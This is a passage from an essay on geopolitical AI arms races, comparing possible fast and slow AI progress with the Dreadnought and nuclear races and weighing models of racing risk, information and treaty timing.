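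The advantage a country needs to win a war also depends on where it fights. Taiwan is about 100 miles from China and thousands of miles from the United States, so American forces would need a larger advantage to win there than to defend Hawaii. Cheap decoys or a few surviving missile submarines could also prevent the stronger side from winning safely, however large its advantage.

### Slow races can still end badly

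Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, rivals can keep rough military parity. The European powers did so with each other, but India and China fell so far behind them that both came under foreign domination even though progress was slow. If capability had doubled only every 30 years, a country with a century's lead would still have been about ten times as strong as its rival. Something similar could happen to a modern state if its rivals cut it off from advanced chips for decades.

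Rough parity did not keep the peace among the European powers either. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, made earlier battleships nearly obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany needed about three years to complete its first comparable ship. By 1914 Britain had 29 such ships and Germany 17. Both had spent enormous sums, and neither had gained the power to dominate the other. The naval race was not the main cause of the First World War, but it helped push Britain towards France and Russia, which made Britain and Germany more likely to be on opposite sides.

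The nuclear arms race lasted about four decades, and the world's stockpile peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. The race also produced weapons that gave both sides more reason to strike first. The United States began deploying missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975. If a missile in a silo carried ten warheads, an attacker could destroy all ten with one or two of its own. The five-year lead did not let the United States win the Cold War by force, and when that lead ended, both sides had more tempting targets.

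A slow race also gives more states time to join. Shulman and Armstrong list the years when the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Going from two rivals to five increases the number of relationships that can break down from one to ten. In the model they describe, the number of competitors also affects the risk of an accident, since states that fear losing may take less care.

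Slow progress also prolongs the danger of war. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, a 20-year race has a 9.5% chance of ending in one. A three-year race would be safer only if its risk stayed below about 3.3% a year, nearly seven times the yearly risk of the slower race. It might exceed that, because a very fast race would give leaders less time to think and more reason to fear defeat.

### Would a faster race be safer?

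In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps starts her argument for a faster race with the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others may see a threat and respond in kind, especially if they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI makes this worse because progress is hidden in code, data and private computer clusters. Kreps thinks similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, and she fears that the years before AGI could bring more such crises.

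Kreps also thinks AGI could reduce misunderstandings. A government considering a blockade or sanctions could use it to simulate how other countries would react. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were most likely to lead to war. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so the uncertain period could be long.

Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's test results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress. She suggests tracking compute and energy use, and acknowledges that a state that shares information while its rival hides it may lose an advantage. The collection's editors question whether states under competitive pressure would become more open. Brundage gives some reason for doubt, noting that AI companies often give outsiders only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes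 held models back for many months.

Better information is also different from faster development. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few and that the United States was ahead. The photographs ended the "missile gap" scare, which building missiles faster would not have done.

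Fast progress also makes information go out of date faster. If a rival's capability doubles every ten years, a six-month-old intelligence report understates it by less than 4%. If it doubles every three months, the report understates it by a factor of four. Uncertainty about rivals might therefore be worse after AGI arrives than before.

More information does not always make competitors more careful. *Racing to the Precipice*, a later paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, modelled teams that could develop AI faster by neglecting safety, and found that the risk was greater when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that scholars have largely neglected the role of incomplete information in races for powerful new technologies. Kreps may be right that a long uncertain period is dangerous, but there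 is little evidence that hurrying through it would be safer.

### What governments could do with the time

More time helps mainly because governments, armies and weapons factories cannot speed up as easily as software. Suppose a threatened state needs five years to develop and deploy a countermeasure. In that time, a rival whose capability doubles every ten years would become 41% more capable, while one whose capability doubles every six months would become about a thousand times more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of development into years or months, which would leave very little time to prepare.

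*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI companies to estimate how a month's delay changes the risk. Delay gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI safe, but it also exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer. In one version of the model, companies put half their effort into research and a takeoff lasts nine months. Rushing by a month then adds 11 percentage points of risk through lost safety knowledge and removes 6.4 points through shorter exposure, a net increase of 4.6 points. If the takeoff lasts 18 months, the net increase is 8.2 points, because each month of exposure is less dangerous.

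Companies in the model therefore race harder when the takeoff is short. They put 95% of their effort into research if the takeoff lasts nine or twelve months, but only 33% if it lasts three years. This supports the view that slower progress would make competition less intense, although the model is about companies and AI accidents rather than states and war.

Time also makes treaties possible, though growth in compute makes them easier to break. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, every version that leaves any time to respond to a violation leaves less after two years than at the start, so governments could not simply wait until an agreement became politically easier. A state with a lead has more time to respond, since its rival must first catch up.

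In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, increase openness, and spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare. Spreading power across more countries could make a sudden takeover less likely, but more governments could then break an agreement or start a crisis.

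If AI progress stayed slow, an AI-driven military race would probably resemble the naval and nuclear races more than the sudden bid for domination that many forecasts describe. States would still race, spending heavily and fearing that they would fall behind, but they would usually have time to respond to what their rivals built. If capability later began to double every few months, slow progress would only have delayed the greatest danger, unless governments had used the time to protect their second-strike forces and agree on enforceable limits.
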